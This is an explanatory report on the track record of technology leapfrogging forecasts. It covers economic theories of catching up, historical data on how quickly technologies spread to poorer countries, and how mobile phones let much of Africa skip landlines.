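# Technology leapfrogging forecasts: their track record and what it implies for the spread of AI

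## What is technology leapfrogging, and how can a forecast of it be checked?

Technology leapfrogging happens when a country adopts a newer technology without first building the older one that richer countries used. Forecasters have predicted it for telephones, banking, electricity, school computers and government paperwork, and more recently for artificial intelligence. Much of the appeal is that a country that starts late might get the same services without paying for the copper wire, power lines and bank branches that rich countries spent decades paying for.

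Ghana's telephones are a typical case, because most Ghanaians skipped the landline stage. In 2000 the country had about one fixed line and less than one mobile subscription per 100 people. By 2017 it still had about one fixed line per 100 people, but it had 127.5 mobile subscriptions, above the world average of 108.9. The figures come from *Leapfrogging*, a 2018 policy brief by UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development.

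Leapfrogging also has a more ambitious meaning, in which a follower overtakes the leader. Ghana did not overtake the countries whose companies designed the handsets and network equipment it bought, and it stayed much poorer than they were. Overtaking is rarer than skipping a technology, and it may involve little skipping. UNCTAD gives South Korea and Singapore as examples of overtaking, in semiconductors and other electronics, but describes gradual progress. Firms assembled imported parts, then made simple components, then harder ones, then modified existing designs, and only after that developed new products. Most leapfrogging forecasts for poorer countries predict skipping, though the people who make them often sound as excited as if they were predicting overtaking.

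### Why a late start might help

The idea that developing late can be an advantage comes mainly from the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron. In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962), he wrote that several late industrialisers had grown at a different speed and in a different way from the countries ahead of them. He therefore thought Marx was only half right to say that an industrial country shows a less developed one its own future.

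Abramovitz (1986), in *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind*, explained how poorer countries could advance faster than the leader. If a leading country replaces a twenty-year-old machine that was the best available when new, it gains twenty years of progress. A poorer country's machine of the same age may have had a design that was already twenty years old when it was installed. Replacing it with the newest model would then bring forty years of progress. The advantage is greatest when a country is far behind, and it shrinks as the country catches up.

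Leapfrogging also depends on timing. Carlota Pérez and Luc Soete argued in 1988 that newcomers get "windows of opportunity" when a technology is new. Pérez restates the case in *Technological change and opportunities for development as a moving target* (2001), which follows a technology through four phases, from first innovation to maturity, and finds that weak players can enter at either end. At the start, investment costs are fairly low, the market has room to grow, much of the knowledge is still public, in universities for example, and nobody has much experience. In the middle phases, the firms that entered first keep the know-how to themselves. At maturity, unskilled labour can do the routine work, but the plant is expensive, the market has stopped growing and there is little productivity left to gain. Electronics was the great window of the 1980s, and the economies that used it successfully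 were mostly a few in East Asia.

*Leapfrogging in International Competition* (Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, 1993) uses a model to show why rich countries might not pursue the same opportunity. The model has two countries, and each becomes more productive with a technology as it gains its own experience of it. A new technology then appears that is better than the old one at equal experience, but neither country has any experience of it yet.

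Suppose wages in the leading country are one and a half times those in the follower. Workers in the leading country make 100 units a day by the old method, and anyone who tries the new method makes 80 at first. A manufacturer in the leading country would lose by switching. A manufacturer in the follower country pays a third less for labour and gives up only a fifth of the output, so its goods undercut the leader's. The condition for entry is A₂(0)/A₁(K) > w*/w, where A₂(0) is the new method's starting productivity, A₁(K) is the leader's productivity with its accumulated experience K, and w*/w is the follower's wage divided by the leader's. In this example, the productivity ratio is 0.80 and the wage ratio is 0.67, so the condition holds. The follower then learns by doing and, if the new method has enough room for improvement, passes the leader.

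Firms in the leading country may foresee this and still not adopt the new technology. In the model, one firm's experience spreads to every firm in its country, so no single firm would recover the losses it made by adopting first. Brezis and colleagues give the example of eighteenth-century Holland, which was strong in shipping, banking and trade and left cotton spinning to the somewhat poorer English.

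In the model, leapfrogging happens only when the wage gap between the leading and lagging countries is large, the new method at first looks poor to experienced producers, experience with the old method is of little use with the new one, and the new method ends up far better. Mobile phones in Ghana do not fit the model, because people in rich countries also bought mobile phones eagerly, even while they still had landlines. The model is about which country makes goods, so it lends little support to forecasts about which countries will use them.

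### What a country needs first

Abramovitz himself distrusted the simple version of the argument, because whatever kept a country behind usually gets in the way of the new technology as well. He said such countries lack "social capability", meaning education and technical competence, along with political, commercial and financial institutions that can run large enterprises. He thought a country has strong potential to grow fast when it is "technologically backward but socially advanced". He also admitted that nobody knows quite what social capability is or how to measure it. That is a problem for forecasting, because after any failure it is easy to conclude that the country lacked it.

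A narrower version of the idea comes from a study of firms, Cohen and Levinthal's *Absorptive Capacity* (1990). They define absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, take it in and put it to commercial use, and argue that it depends mostly on what the firm already knows. They cite an experiment in which students who had learned the programming language Pascal picked up another, LISP, much more effectively than students who started with LISP. A firm that fails to invest early in a field may be shut out of it later. Economists have since applied the concept to whole countries.

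This is hard to reconcile with Pérez's view that earlier experience can even be a handicap. Both views are probably right, but about different technologies. Steinmueller (2001), in *ICTs and the possibilities for leapfrogging by developing countries*, gives examples on each side from information and communication technology. Nobody needs to learn to punch cards for a mainframe before learning to program, and software that lays out circuit boards made the skill of drafting them by hand largely irrelevant. But a firm that wants to make the tiny circuits inside a watch benefits from earlier work on miniature parts. Steinmueller adds that latecomers must be able to buy the equipment and know-how, citing Soete (1985), *International diffusion of technology, industrial development and technological leapfrogging*. Patent holders may decline to license their technology.

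A technology also needs complements, which are the other things that make it work or make it useful, such as electricity, skills, data in local languages or competent administration. UNCTAD describes a project in Mozambique that used low-cost drones to help small farmers raise crop production by 41 per cent with 9 per cent less water. The project also trained local drone operators, sent farmers advice they could act on, and relied on mobile phones that people already had. Without these, the drones would have produced only photographs. Skipping an old technology doesn't remove the need for complements, and it can remove a source of them if people learned the skills from the old technology.

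Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson (2026), in *Technology and Economic Development*, model both the advantages and disadvantages of being behind the technological frontier. Firms in countries behind the frontier improve quickly by borrowing technology, which is easier the further behind they are. Weak schools, bad management, scarce credit and technology designed for other conditions slow them down. In the long run these forces balance, and every country grows at the same rate as the frontier, each at its own distance behind it. Being behind keeps a poor country from falling ever further back, but the gap does not close unless the country gets better at absorbing technology. Their evidence consists of correlations across countries and firms, which are consistent with the model but don't prove it.

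### Forecasts, targets and slogans

A forecast gives a number and a date, such as 70 per cent of adults in a certain country owning a mobile phone by 2020, so anyone can check it when that date comes.

Like a forecast, a target has a number and a date, but it describes what somebody wants. In 2015 the members of the United Nations adopted the goal of universal access to electricity by 2030. If they miss it, that won't necessarily mean a prediction failed, because governments often set goals they know are ambitious. It is easy to check whether they met the goal, but the result reflects money and effort at least as much as foresight. A target counts as a forecast only if the people who set it also said they expected to meet it.

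"Africa will leapfrog" is a slogan. It has no number and no date, and nothing that happens could contradict it.

Some statements resemble forecasts but don't predict what will happen. UNCTAD reports a calculation that, in 2030, small off-grid solar systems would be the cheapest way to supply 84 per cent of Malawi's population. The calculation shows what would cost least if every household got power, but doesn't predict how many will. It also assumes that a household uses 22 kilowatt-hours a year, roughly enough for a few efficient bulbs in the evening and a phone charger.

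### Four tests

Even a proper forecast usually contains several claims, and some may come true while others fail. For example, a hypothetical forecast made in 2010 about an invented country might read: "By 2020, 70 per cent of adults will own a mobile phone. The country will never need a landline network. Farmers will earn 15 per cent more because they can phone around for prices."

| Test | Question | What happened by 2020 | Result |
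|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Did the technology reach the forecast number by the forecast date? | 74 per cent of adults own a mobile phone | Pass |
| Skipping | Did the country really bypass the older stage? | Fixed lines stayed at one per 100 people | Pass |
| Use | Do people use it as intensively as people in rich countries do? | Owners talk for 30 minutes a month, against 200 in rich countries | Fail |
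| Benefit | Did the forecast gain appear? | Farm incomes rose 6 per cent where there was a signal and 5 per cent where there was none | Fail |

The forecaster was right about the phones. Farmers rang round and learned that maize sold for more in the next town, but they lacked a necessary complement, a road fit for a lorry, so they kept selling to the same trader at the same price. Comparing districts with and without a signal also matters here, because if incomes had risen by 15 per cent in both, the forecast figure would have been correct even though the phones hadn't caused the rise.

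Each test has its difficulties. Whether a technology has arrived depends on what the forecaster counted. Ghana has 127.5 mobile subscriptions per 100 people, but many people keep several SIM cards and others have none. Skipping can be partial, since a country may do without wires to each house and still need cables between its towns. Few forecasts mention use, although light use is a common reason why a technology arrives without bringing the gains. Benefit is the hardest to measure and the one people care about most. UNCTAD is enthusiastic about African mobile phones, but it says that the economic impact of information and communication technology appears smaller in sub-Saharan Africa than in other regions.

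### Judging a forecast before its date

These tests work only once the forecast date has passed. Until then, one can judge a forecast by how similar past forecasts fared. The set of past cases chosen for comparison is the reference class, and the share of those cases in which a given outcome occurred is the base rate. If 15 of 20 comparable forecasts had passed the test of arrival and 4 had passed the test of benefit, the base rates would be 75 and 20 per cent. These rates are a starting point, to be adjusted when there is good reason to think the new case differs.

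Starting there helps because people who look only at the case in hand tend to be too optimistic. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made this argument in the 1970s, and Kahneman liked to illustrate it with his own experience on a team writing a school textbook in Israel. Every member, including an expert on curricula, guessed that they would finish in about two years. The expert then recalled similar teams and said that about 40 per cent had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years. The book took eight years.

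Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, found the same bias in public works. He and two colleagues compared forecast and actual costs for 258 road, rail, bridge and tunnel projects, and nearly nine in ten cost more than forecast. Flyvbjerg suspects that optimism is not the only cause, because promoters who want approval have a motive to understate costs. Agencies that need donors and companies that sell laptops to education ministries have a similar motive.

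This method can go wrong in the choice of reference class. Abramovitz examined 16 countries from 1870 to 1979 and found that those with the lowest productivity at the start generally grew fastest. The rank correlation between initial productivity and growth was −0.97, where −1 would mean a perfect inverse ranking. But, as he made clear, all 16 countries had industrialised by the end of the period. The sample leaves out places that started poor and stayed poor, so it can make catching up look nearly automatic. A collection of well-known leapfrogging stories has the same defect, because failed forecasts are harder to find. A reference class can also be too small to tell us much. With seven technologies, one more or one fewer success changes the base rate by 14 percentage points.

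## How quickly have new technologies reached poorer countries over two centuries?

Since the Industrial Revolution, new technologies have reached poorer countries with shorter and shorter delays, but those countries still use most of them much less than rich countries do. The evidence comes largely from the economist Diego Comin and his co-authors, whose data cover 104 technologies over about 200 years, from cotton spindles to the internet. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries and finds that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2018) covers 25 technologies in 139 countries and also estimates how heavily each country used those it had adopted.

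The newest estimates come from *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, published by the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. They repeated the exercise with 31 technologies, adding solar and wind power, electric cars and three generations of mobile networks.

### One curve, moved sideways or down

*The Intensive Margin of Technology Adoption* infers when a technology arrived in a country from the shape of the growth that followed, because the date of the first telephone tells us little about a country. One graph shows landline calls, relative to the size of the economy, for six countries including the United States, Japan and Burkina Faso. The six lines look much like copies of a single curve in different positions. A country's curve is further to the right if the technology arrived later, because the country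 reaches every level of use later, and lower if the country has less of the technology even long after it arrives.

Fink and colleagues give a simplified equation for the curve:

y = β₁ + β₂t + β₃ ln(t − τ − D) + ε

Here y is the logarithm of the amount of the technology in a country, such as the number of computers or the output of steel, in year t. The technology was invented in year τ and reached the country after an adoption lag of D years, so t − τ − D is the number of years since it arrived. β₁ sets the height of the curve, β₂ is the steady yearly growth from improvements in the technology, β₃ sets the strength of the early spurt, and ε is the difference between the data and the curve.

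The logarithmic term makes it possible to estimate the lag. Suppose a technology dates from 1900, reaches one country after 10 years and another after 40, and β₃ equals 1. In 1950 the early adopter has had it for 40 years and the late adopter for 10, so the term gives the early adopter four times as much. Over the next decade it adds 25 per cent to the early adopter's total and doubles the late adopter's. By 2100 the early adopter's lead from this term has shrunk to 19 per cent. Growth that is still slowing sharply therefore suggests recent arrival, and a gap that persists for many decades comes mostly from β₁.

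The early spurt happens because each new version of a technology brings a country large gains when it has only a few versions and small gains when it already has many, as Comin and Hobijn (2008) explain in an earlier version of their paper.

The full equation also allows for income, since a richer country would buy more telephones anyway. It assumes that, for any one technology, β₂ and β₃ are the same everywhere, and Comin and Mestieri estimate them from the United States, Britain and France. If curves in poorer countries naturally bend differently, the difference will show up as an early or late arrival. When Comin and Mestieri let the bend vary, they could not reject a common one in 94 per cent of cases, and the lags barely changed. The first result is only modest reassurance, because tests on short, noisy series seldom reject anything.

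A bigger worry is that researchers had to discard many of their estimates. Comin and Mestieri kept only the 65 per cent that were precise and did not imply that a technology was adopted well before it was invented. Most of the rest lacked data on the early, curved part of the adoption path. Fink and colleagues kept 57 per cent of theirs.

### How the delays shrank

Comin and Mestieri fitted a trend to adoption lags by year of invention, separately for 17 "Western" countries (including Japan) and for all others. For a technology invented in 1820, the trend gives a lag of about 37 years in the West and 79 elsewhere. For one invented in 1983, the date they use for the internet, it gives about 11 and 14 years, so the gap between the groups fell from about 42 years to 3. Comin and Hobijn found that adoption sped up throughout the two centuries, beginning long before computers or modern globalisation.

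Fink and colleagues estimate that the average lag over all technologies and countries is 41 years. The table gives a selection of their estimates, with intensity as a percentage of the level in advanced economies.

| Technology | Year of invention used | Average lag (years) | Average intensity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton spindles | 1779 | 117 | 86 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 28 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 46 |
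| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 24 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 81 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 43 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 50 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 44 |
| 2G network | 1991 | 8 | 110 |
| 3G network | 2001 | 7 | 98 |
| 4G network | 2009 | 2 | 135 |

The figures in the lag column depend heavily on the starting date, so they don't simply rank how easily technologies spread. Solar power's lag is counted from 1954, when Bell Labs made a silicon cell, decades before anyone could generate much electricity cheaply that way. The lag for 4G is counted from 2009, when Norwegians could already buy the service. Solar's 56-year lag probably reflects the wait for a cheap product more than slow adoption in poorer countries.

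The electric car figure looks even worse. The lag is measured from a 1973 General Motors prototype, and it averages 37 years with a standard deviation of only one year. The data begin in 2010, exactly 37 years after the prototype, so the estimate seems to reflect little more than the year the data start.

The averages also understate how long new technologies take to arrive. In data that end in 2023, a technology that dates from 2009 can have a lag of at most 14 years, and the average leaves out countries the technology has not reached. This exaggerates how much the spread of technology has sped up, but it cannot explain all of the change. Steam and motor ships took 119 years on average and the telephone 51, and both have had well over a century to arrive.

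Extending the trend forward is risky too. Fink and colleagues estimate that lags shorten with each later year of invention, by 1.22 per cent in developing economies and 0.68 per cent in advanced ones. The two trend lines cross at about 1980, so they wrongly imply that poorer countries received anything invented since then before rich countries did.

When Fink and colleagues analysed post-1990 technologies separately, advanced economies pulled ahead again, with lags shortening by 7.0 per cent a year against 5.4 per cent in developing economies. But the figure for advanced economies rests on 12 observations and has a standard error of 3.5 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from about zero to 14 per cent. All the observations for both groups come from three technologies, 2G, 3G and 4G. These numbers cannot show whether new technologies are still reaching poorer countries at a pace that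 closes the gap. The paper's abstract doesn't help either, because it gives an average lag of 15 years for technologies after 2000, while the paper's table gives 7 years for 3G and 2 for 4G.

### Choosing a reference class for arrival

Estimates suggest that a forecast of when a new technology will reach Kenya should rely more on how long similar technologies took to reach other countries than on how long other technologies took to reach Kenya. Fink and colleagues found that technology alone accounts for about 58 per cent of the variation in lags and country alone for about 28 per cent. These shares overlap, partly because the data cover different technologies in different countries, and together the two factors account for 72 per cent. Comin and Hobijn's earlier split was similar, with 54 per cent for technology, 18 for country and 11 for the overlap.

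A forecast of when a new technology will reach a country should therefore take its base rate from technologies of similar age, cost and equipment needs, then adjust for the country. For example, the telegraph's arrival in Kenya is a poor guide to the arrival of satellite internet there.

However, the 58 per cent figure probably overstates how much a technology's own character matters. It also reflects the general speeding-up of adoption over time and the arbitrary starting dates. Because it measures variation in years, centuries-old technologies with very long lags dominate it. Differences between countries may matter relatively more among recent digital technologies, whose average lags range from only 2 to 14 years.

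*Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito) found that the ranking of countries by how much they adopt is very similar from one technology to the next. A country's history is therefore a good guide to whether it will be among the leaders or the laggards in adopting a new technology, though not to how many years the technology will take to reach all countries. Comin and Hobijn identify exceptions in Japan from the later nineteenth century, and in South Korea and the other "East Asian Tigers" after 1950, which cut their lags substantially while their economies were growing very fast.

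### Why heavy use did not follow

The gap in use, by contrast, widened. On Comin and Mestieri's trend, intensity of use outside the West is about 55 per cent of the Western level for technologies invented in 1820 and about 24 per cent for those invented in 1983. The trend is loose, as year of invention explains 11 per cent of the variation in intensity outside the West, compared with 41 per cent of the variation in lags. By eye, a single drop around 1860 fits the data almost as well as a steady decline, though the steady decline fits better statistically. Still, the gap widened in every alternative version that Comin and Mestieri tried.

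The commonly quoted averages, 47 per cent from Comin and Mestieri and 53 per cent from Fink and colleagues, are too favourable because they include the rich countries themselves, which are at 100 per cent by construction. Without the rich countries, Comin and Mestieri's average falls to about 36 per cent. A later table by Fink and colleagues gives 44 per cent for developing economies.

Intensity is a quantity in the model, so 44 per cent does not mean 44 telephones for every 100 in a rich country. Comin and Mestieri's central estimate implies that 1 per cent more intensity goes with about 4.6 per cent more output from the technology, other things equal, so a country at half the Western intensity would have far less than half the output. The percentages are better for comparing technologies than for picturing daily life.

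This divergence is compatible with another result from Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, who found that countries' levels of use of a typical technology converge by about 4 per cent a year. As a technology ages, late adopters go through their early spurt of growth and the part of the gap that comes from lateness fades, as in the example of the two countries above, but the part that comes from light use remains. That remaining part is larger for newer technologies.

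Comin and Mestieri do not try to explain why use diverged. The most convincing explanation is that a technology needs different conditions to arrive in a country than to be used heavily there. A single importer, foreign company or ministry can bring a technology in. The World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* (2008), the fullest official study of the subject, attributes faster arrival to trade, foreign investment and contact with emigrants, all of which grew quickly. It found much slower progress in what countries need to spread a technology at home, chiefly skills, credit and rules that let new firms start and expand.

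The differences between technologies mostly fit this account. In Comin and Mestieri's estimates, average intensity is about 83 per cent for spindles, 73 per cent for mail and 69 per cent for steel made by the older methods, which a few companies or a post office can run. It is about 24 per cent for harvesters, 27 per cent for cars and 30 per cent for tractors, which need many buyers as well as roads or credit. Exceptions include the oxygen furnace for making steel, at 37 per cent. Twenty-five technologies are too few to separate this explanation from others, such as powerful interests keeping a new technology out.

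National averages also hide how unevenly a technology has spread within a country. The World Bank reports that in June 2007 India had 52.3 telephone subscriptions per 100 people in its cities and 6.5 per 100 in the countryside, where more than 70 per cent of Indians lived. The gap between companies was also wide, with the best firms in most Indian industries about five times as productive as the average firm.

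Light use of new technologies may account for much of the income gap between the West and the rest of the world. By Comin and Mestieri's figures, average income in the West was 1.9 times that of the rest of the world in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. When they put their estimated lags and intensities of use into a growth model, the gap widened by a factor of 2.95, about three quarters of the actual widening. When they held intensity at its pre-industrial level and let only the lags change, the income ratio in 2000 was almost the same as in 1820. Lags contributed a lot to the widening in the nineteenth century, but light use accounted for most of it in the twentieth.

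This result depends on technology use affecting income, but poverty surely also reduces technology use. Comin and Mestieri's main estimates assume that demand for a technology rises in proportion to income. When they instead estimated the relationship from American, British and French history, demand rose considerably faster than income, which would make light use in poor countries less surprising. The yearly widening of the gap in intensity of use then shrank only slightly, from 0.50 to 0.44 per cent. That removes the simplest objection, but the model still describes only the effects of light use, not its cause.

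### Did mobile networks reverse the pattern?

Fink and colleagues believe that recent digital technologies have not followed the earlier pattern. They estimate that intensity in developing economies is 110 per cent of the level in advanced economies for 2G, 98 per cent for 3G and 135 per cent for 4G, and call this compelling evidence of leapfrogging.

The coverage data are much weaker evidence than that. For 2G, 3G and 4G, they count everyone who lives where there is a signal, including a farmer with no phone and a family that owns a smartphone but cannot afford data. Coverage also cannot exceed 100 per cent of the population, so a rich country that reached that level early cannot stay ahead, however much data its people use. On the four tests from the first section, coverage is evidence of arrival but not of use. It is not evidence of skipping either, because the estimates do not include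 telephone lines.

The other digital technologies in the same set of estimates look ordinary, with no sign that poorer countries overtook richer ones. Average intensity is 43 per cent for mobile phones, 44 per cent for the internet and 50 per cent for personal computers, even with the advanced economies included.

The network estimates are also based only on the countries that passed the filter. Fink and colleagues kept 23 of the 110 countries with 2G data and 32 of the 54 with 4G data.

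The wider finding that the gap in use has started to close for technologies invented after 1990 has the same weakness. In developing economies, intensity of use falls by 0.29 per cent for each later year of invention before 1990 and rises by 1.2 per cent for each later year after that. But the only technologies in the data from after 1990 are 2G, 3G and 4G, so the reversal comes entirely from a switch to measuring coverage instead of use. Poorer countries may be closing the gap in use of digital technology, but showing this would require figures on calls, data or hours online.

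### How many technologies got past a foothold

The World Bank's 2008 report used the same family of historical data but measured this more directly, by counting how often a technology that had gained a foothold in a country later became common there. The unit is a country-technology pair, so tractors in Peru are one pair and tractors in Ghana another. The thresholds of 5, 25 and 50 per cent are shares of the average level in the ten countries that use the technology most.

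| When the technology dates from | Developing-country pairs that reached 5% | Went on to 25% | Went on to 50% | Share reaching 25% in high-income OECD countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800s | 216 | 38 (18%) | 8 (4%) | 76% |
| 1900–50 | 318 | 106 (33%) | 34 (11%) | 69% |
| 1950–75 | 98 | 24 (24%) | 4 (4%) | 91% |
| 1975–2000 | 67 | 24 (36%) | 6 (9%) | 93% |

Over all four periods, 192 of 699 footholds in developing countries (27 per cent) grew to a quarter of the leaders' level, and 52 (7 per cent) grew to half. Among high-income OECD members, the shares were 78 and 56 per cent. Income mattered within the developing world too. For technologies from 1950–75, 24 footholds in upper-middle-income countries grew to a quarter of the leaders' level, while none of the 37 in poorer countries did.

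These numbers are easy to misquote because the 25 per cent threshold is a quarter of the leaders' level, which can be a small amount, rather than a quarter of a country's own market. The report's overview also presents the figures as shares of developing countries, although the table counts pairs, and it gives 33 per cent for the newest technologies where the table's figures work out to 36.

The International Monetary Fund (2008), summarising the report, wrote that a new technology took more than 50 years to reach most countries in the early 1900s and about 16 years by the 2000s. In the World Bank's table, those figures are the average time to reach the 5 per cent threshold, and only for country-technology pairs that later reached 25 per cent. The averages therefore exclude the failures, which were the majority in developing countries. A forecaster who applies them to any country and any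 technology will be too optimistic.

However, the table makes the newest technologies look worse than they were. Its data end no later than 2007, so a technology from the 1990s had little time to pass 25 per cent, and mobile phones were then still spreading fast in the countries that had few. The World Bank wrote that many developing countries "never reach" the higher thresholds, but for the last row the data show only that they had not reached them yet.

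Among the oldest technologies, some of the pairs that stalled may be cases of successful leapfrogging. If a country gave up on the telegraph because its people could telephone, the telegraph there would appear in the first row as a technology that gained a foothold but failed to spread.

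## Did mobile phones and the mobile internet let poorer countries skip fixed lines?

Mobile phones let hundreds of millions of people in poorer countries skip the household landline, far more than early forecasts predicted. The mobile internet then spread over the same towers, but most Africans within range of it do not use it. The network still needs the kind of cables and electricity supply that rich countries built.

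### The aim of a telephone for everyone

In 1982 the members of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, set up a commission on the shortage of telephones in poorer countries, chaired by the British diplomat Sir Donald Maitland. The Maitland Commission's report, *The Missing Link* (Independent Commission for World Wide Telecommunications Development, 1985), estimated that the world had about 600 million telephones, three-quarters of them in nine rich countries. Two-thirds of the world's people had no access to a telephone, and Tokyo had more telephones than all of Africa.

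The commission saw no good reason why nearly everyone should not be within easy reach of a telephone by the early twenty-first century. Its members admitted that this was ambitious, but believed their recommendations would achieve it if governments and companies carried them out. The goal was therefore a target with a conditional forecast attached, and it specified neither a distance nor an exact date. According to ITU's 2005 review, *The “Missing Link” and the Digital Divide*, planners later took "easy reach" in rural areas to mean a telephone within two hours' walk of every person by 2000.

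The commission expected to reach its goal mainly by extending the public telephone system. It discussed radio links and satellites for remote places, but mentioned cellular networks only briefly, as a way to make better use of scarce radio frequencies. The world then had fewer than a million mobile phones. The ITU later acknowledged that the commission had not foreseen the growth of mobile phones or the internet.

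Rural Africa probably missed the commission's target date. In 1999 only 10 per cent of Africans lived within range of a mobile signal, and landlines were rare outside the towns. By 2008, 60 per cent lived within range. ITU (2026) estimates that 97 per cent of the world's people live within reach of at least a 3G network, the first generation of mobile technology designed for internet use. If being within range of a signal counts as easy reach, the world has very nearly met the commission's aim, some years late and with a technology that the commission hardly considered.

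### Forecasts that were far too low

In 1999 the Kenyan operator Safaricom forecast that Kenya would have three million mobile subscribers by 2020. *Mobile Phones and Economic Development in Africa* (Aker and Mbiti, 2010) reports that the country had 17 million subscriptions by 2009, more than 14 million of them with Safaricom. By the end of 2020 Kenya had more than 60 million, about twenty times the forecast. Many Kenyans have several SIM cards, but even if two-thirds of these subscriptions were duplicates, there would still have been more than six times as many subscribers as Safaricom forecast.

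Mobile subscriptions across Africa rose from 16 million in 2000 to 376 million in 2008. Aker and Mbiti note that over roughly the same decade, African telephone companies added only 2.4 million landlines to the 8.2 million they had in 1998. In ITU's review, by contrast, the number of African landlines tripled from 7.1 million between the time of the Maitland Commission and 2003. The counts most likely differ because the lower one leaves out North Africa. Aker and Mbiti's 8.2 million lines served 1.4 per cent of the population, which implies about 590 million people, close to the population of sub-Saharan Africa at the time. On either count, nearly all the growth came from mobile phones.

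Skipping landlines was much more typical of Africa than of poorer countries in general. China built both networks at once, going from 0.3 landlines per 100 people in 1985 to 20.9 in 2003, when it had 21.5 mobile phones per 100. India still had more landlines than mobile phones in 2003, with 4.6 and 2.5 per 100 people. A 2003 forecast that all poorer countries would skip landlines would have been wrong about the largest of them.

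Later forecasts were much closer, and at least one was too high. In 2014 the GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators, expected sub-Saharan Africa to have 525 million individual subscribers in 2020, or 49 per cent of the population, according to a summary by Nyanchama (2014) in *GSMA*. The GSMA's count for the end of 2020 was about 495 million, or 46 per cent. Forecasters in 2014 had fifteen years of rapid growth to go on, whereas Safaricom in 1999 had almost none.

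### Why phones spread so fast

Most of the saving came from not having to wire each house. The Maitland Commission estimated that the wires between the local exchange and the customer made up about 30 per cent of the capital cost of a telephone network in cities and as much as 80 per cent in the countryside, where a line normally cost five times as much. A mobile base station serves everyone within 5 to 10 kilometres, so in a district with 50 people per square kilometre, one station would reach roughly 4,000 to 16,000 people, and adding a customer would not require another wire.

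Operators still built first where it paid best. Aker and Mbiti describe a study by Buys, Dasgupta, Thomas and Wheeler (2009), who mapped mobile coverage in detail across sub-Saharan Africa. A place was more likely to have a tower if it had more people and higher incomes, and less likely if it was high, steep or far from a main road or a large city. Towers were also more common in countries where operators competed harder. This fits the ITU's view that opening telephone markets to competition did much to widen access, though governments that allowed competition may also have governed better in other ways.

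Existing landlines were often bad. Kenyan firms told World Bank surveyors that their landlines failed an average of 36 days a year. A new line took about 100 days to get, and most firms paid a bribe for it, averaging 117 US dollars in a country where average income was about 780 dollars a year. By 2003, between 83 and 93 per cent of the firms surveyed in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda had mobile phones. In a more extreme case, civil war destroyed Lebanon's landlines, and by the late 1990s mobile phones were common there while Londoners still queued for phone boxes, according to the World Economic Forum's 2015 article *Can developing countries skip the landline?*

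Ordinary people adopted mobile phones later than firms because handsets were expensive. Aker and Mbiti estimate that around 2009 the cheapest phone in Kenya cost half the average monthly income, and in Niger it cost as much as five days' millet for a family of five. Prepaid credit removed the other obstacle, the monthly contract. An operator that bills at the end of the month is lending money, so it wants customers with a steady income and a fixed address. With prepaid credit the customer pays first, so the operator can sell to anybody. In Kenya the caller pays for the call, so even a phone with no credit can receive calls.

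Early mobile phone owners were mostly young, educated, better-off men in cities. Cheaper handsets and smaller airtime cards then brought in poorer, older and rural people. The share of Kenyans who owned a phone rose from 27 per cent in 2006 to 47 per cent in 2009, but 80 per cent said in 2009 that they could use one, because a third of Kenyans shared their phones with friends or relatives. Subscription figures leave out people who rely on a shared phone, and count people with several SIM cards more than once.

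Phones also became more useful as more people had them, which economists call a network effect. WIPO's *Connect, adopt, absorb*, a chapter in a 2026 report, describes the typical result as slow growth at first, then a rapid rise once enough people have joined. With 10 phones there are 45 possible pairs of callers, and with 100 there are 4,950, or 110 times as many. That exaggerates the gain, since most people call only a few others, but the network effect helps explain why a forecaster who extended the first few years of sales in a straight line would have been badly wrong.

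These causes worked together, and it is hard to say how much each contributed. Prepaid credit and sharing probably explain most of Safaricom's error, because both changed who could be a customer. If a forecaster in 1999 counted only the Kenyans who could pay a monthly bill for their own phone, three million may have seemed a high estimate.

### Did countries with few landlines gain more?

If mobile phones made up for missing landlines, they should have raised economic growth most where landlines were scarce. Leonard Waverman, Meloria Meschi and Melvyn Fuss tested this in 2005, using data on 92 countries from 1980 to 2003. They estimated that a developing country with 10 more mobile phones per 100 people than an otherwise identical one would have grown 0.59 percentage points a year faster. The effect was about twice as large in developing countries as in rich ones, which they attributed to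 rich countries already having landlines.

The result favours leapfrogging, but it isn't strong evidence. Countries that grow fast for other reasons also buy more phones, and statistical methods for telling whether phones cause growth or growth leads to more phones work poorly with 92 countries. Rich and poor countries also differ in much more than their landlines. Vodafone, a mobile operator with large African interests, published the study. The Maitland Commission had the same problem with landlines twenty years earlier, noting that countries with more telephones were richer but that nobody had made clear which caused which.

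Studies of single markets are more convincing. Robert Jensen's 2007 study followed sardine fishermen in the Indian state of Kerala between 1997 and 2001, as mobile towers reached different parts of the coast at different times. This let him compare markets that had a signal with markets that did not yet have one. Before phones, some boats landed at a beach with too many fish and threw part of the catch away, while buyers at another beach went short. With phones, fishermen called ahead to choose where to land. The waste almost disappeared, their profits rose by about 8 per cent and consumer prices fell by about 4 per cent.

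These gains came from having a telephone, whether fixed or mobile. The Maitland Commission described small farmers in Sri Lanka who used newly installed telephones to check coconut and fruit prices in Colombo. They had been selling at 50 to 60 per cent of the Colombo price and then got 80 to 90 per cent. But the commission warned that a telephone could do little for trade without adequate transport.

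Aker and Mbiti reached a similar judgement about mobile phones in Africa. A trader in Niger can make a two-minute call instead of travelling two to four hours to a market 65 kilometres away, which they estimated halves the cost of finding out a price. They concluded that phones had made certain farm and labour markets work better, but that the evidence was limited to particular countries and sectors. They did not expect phones to do much for development without other public investment.

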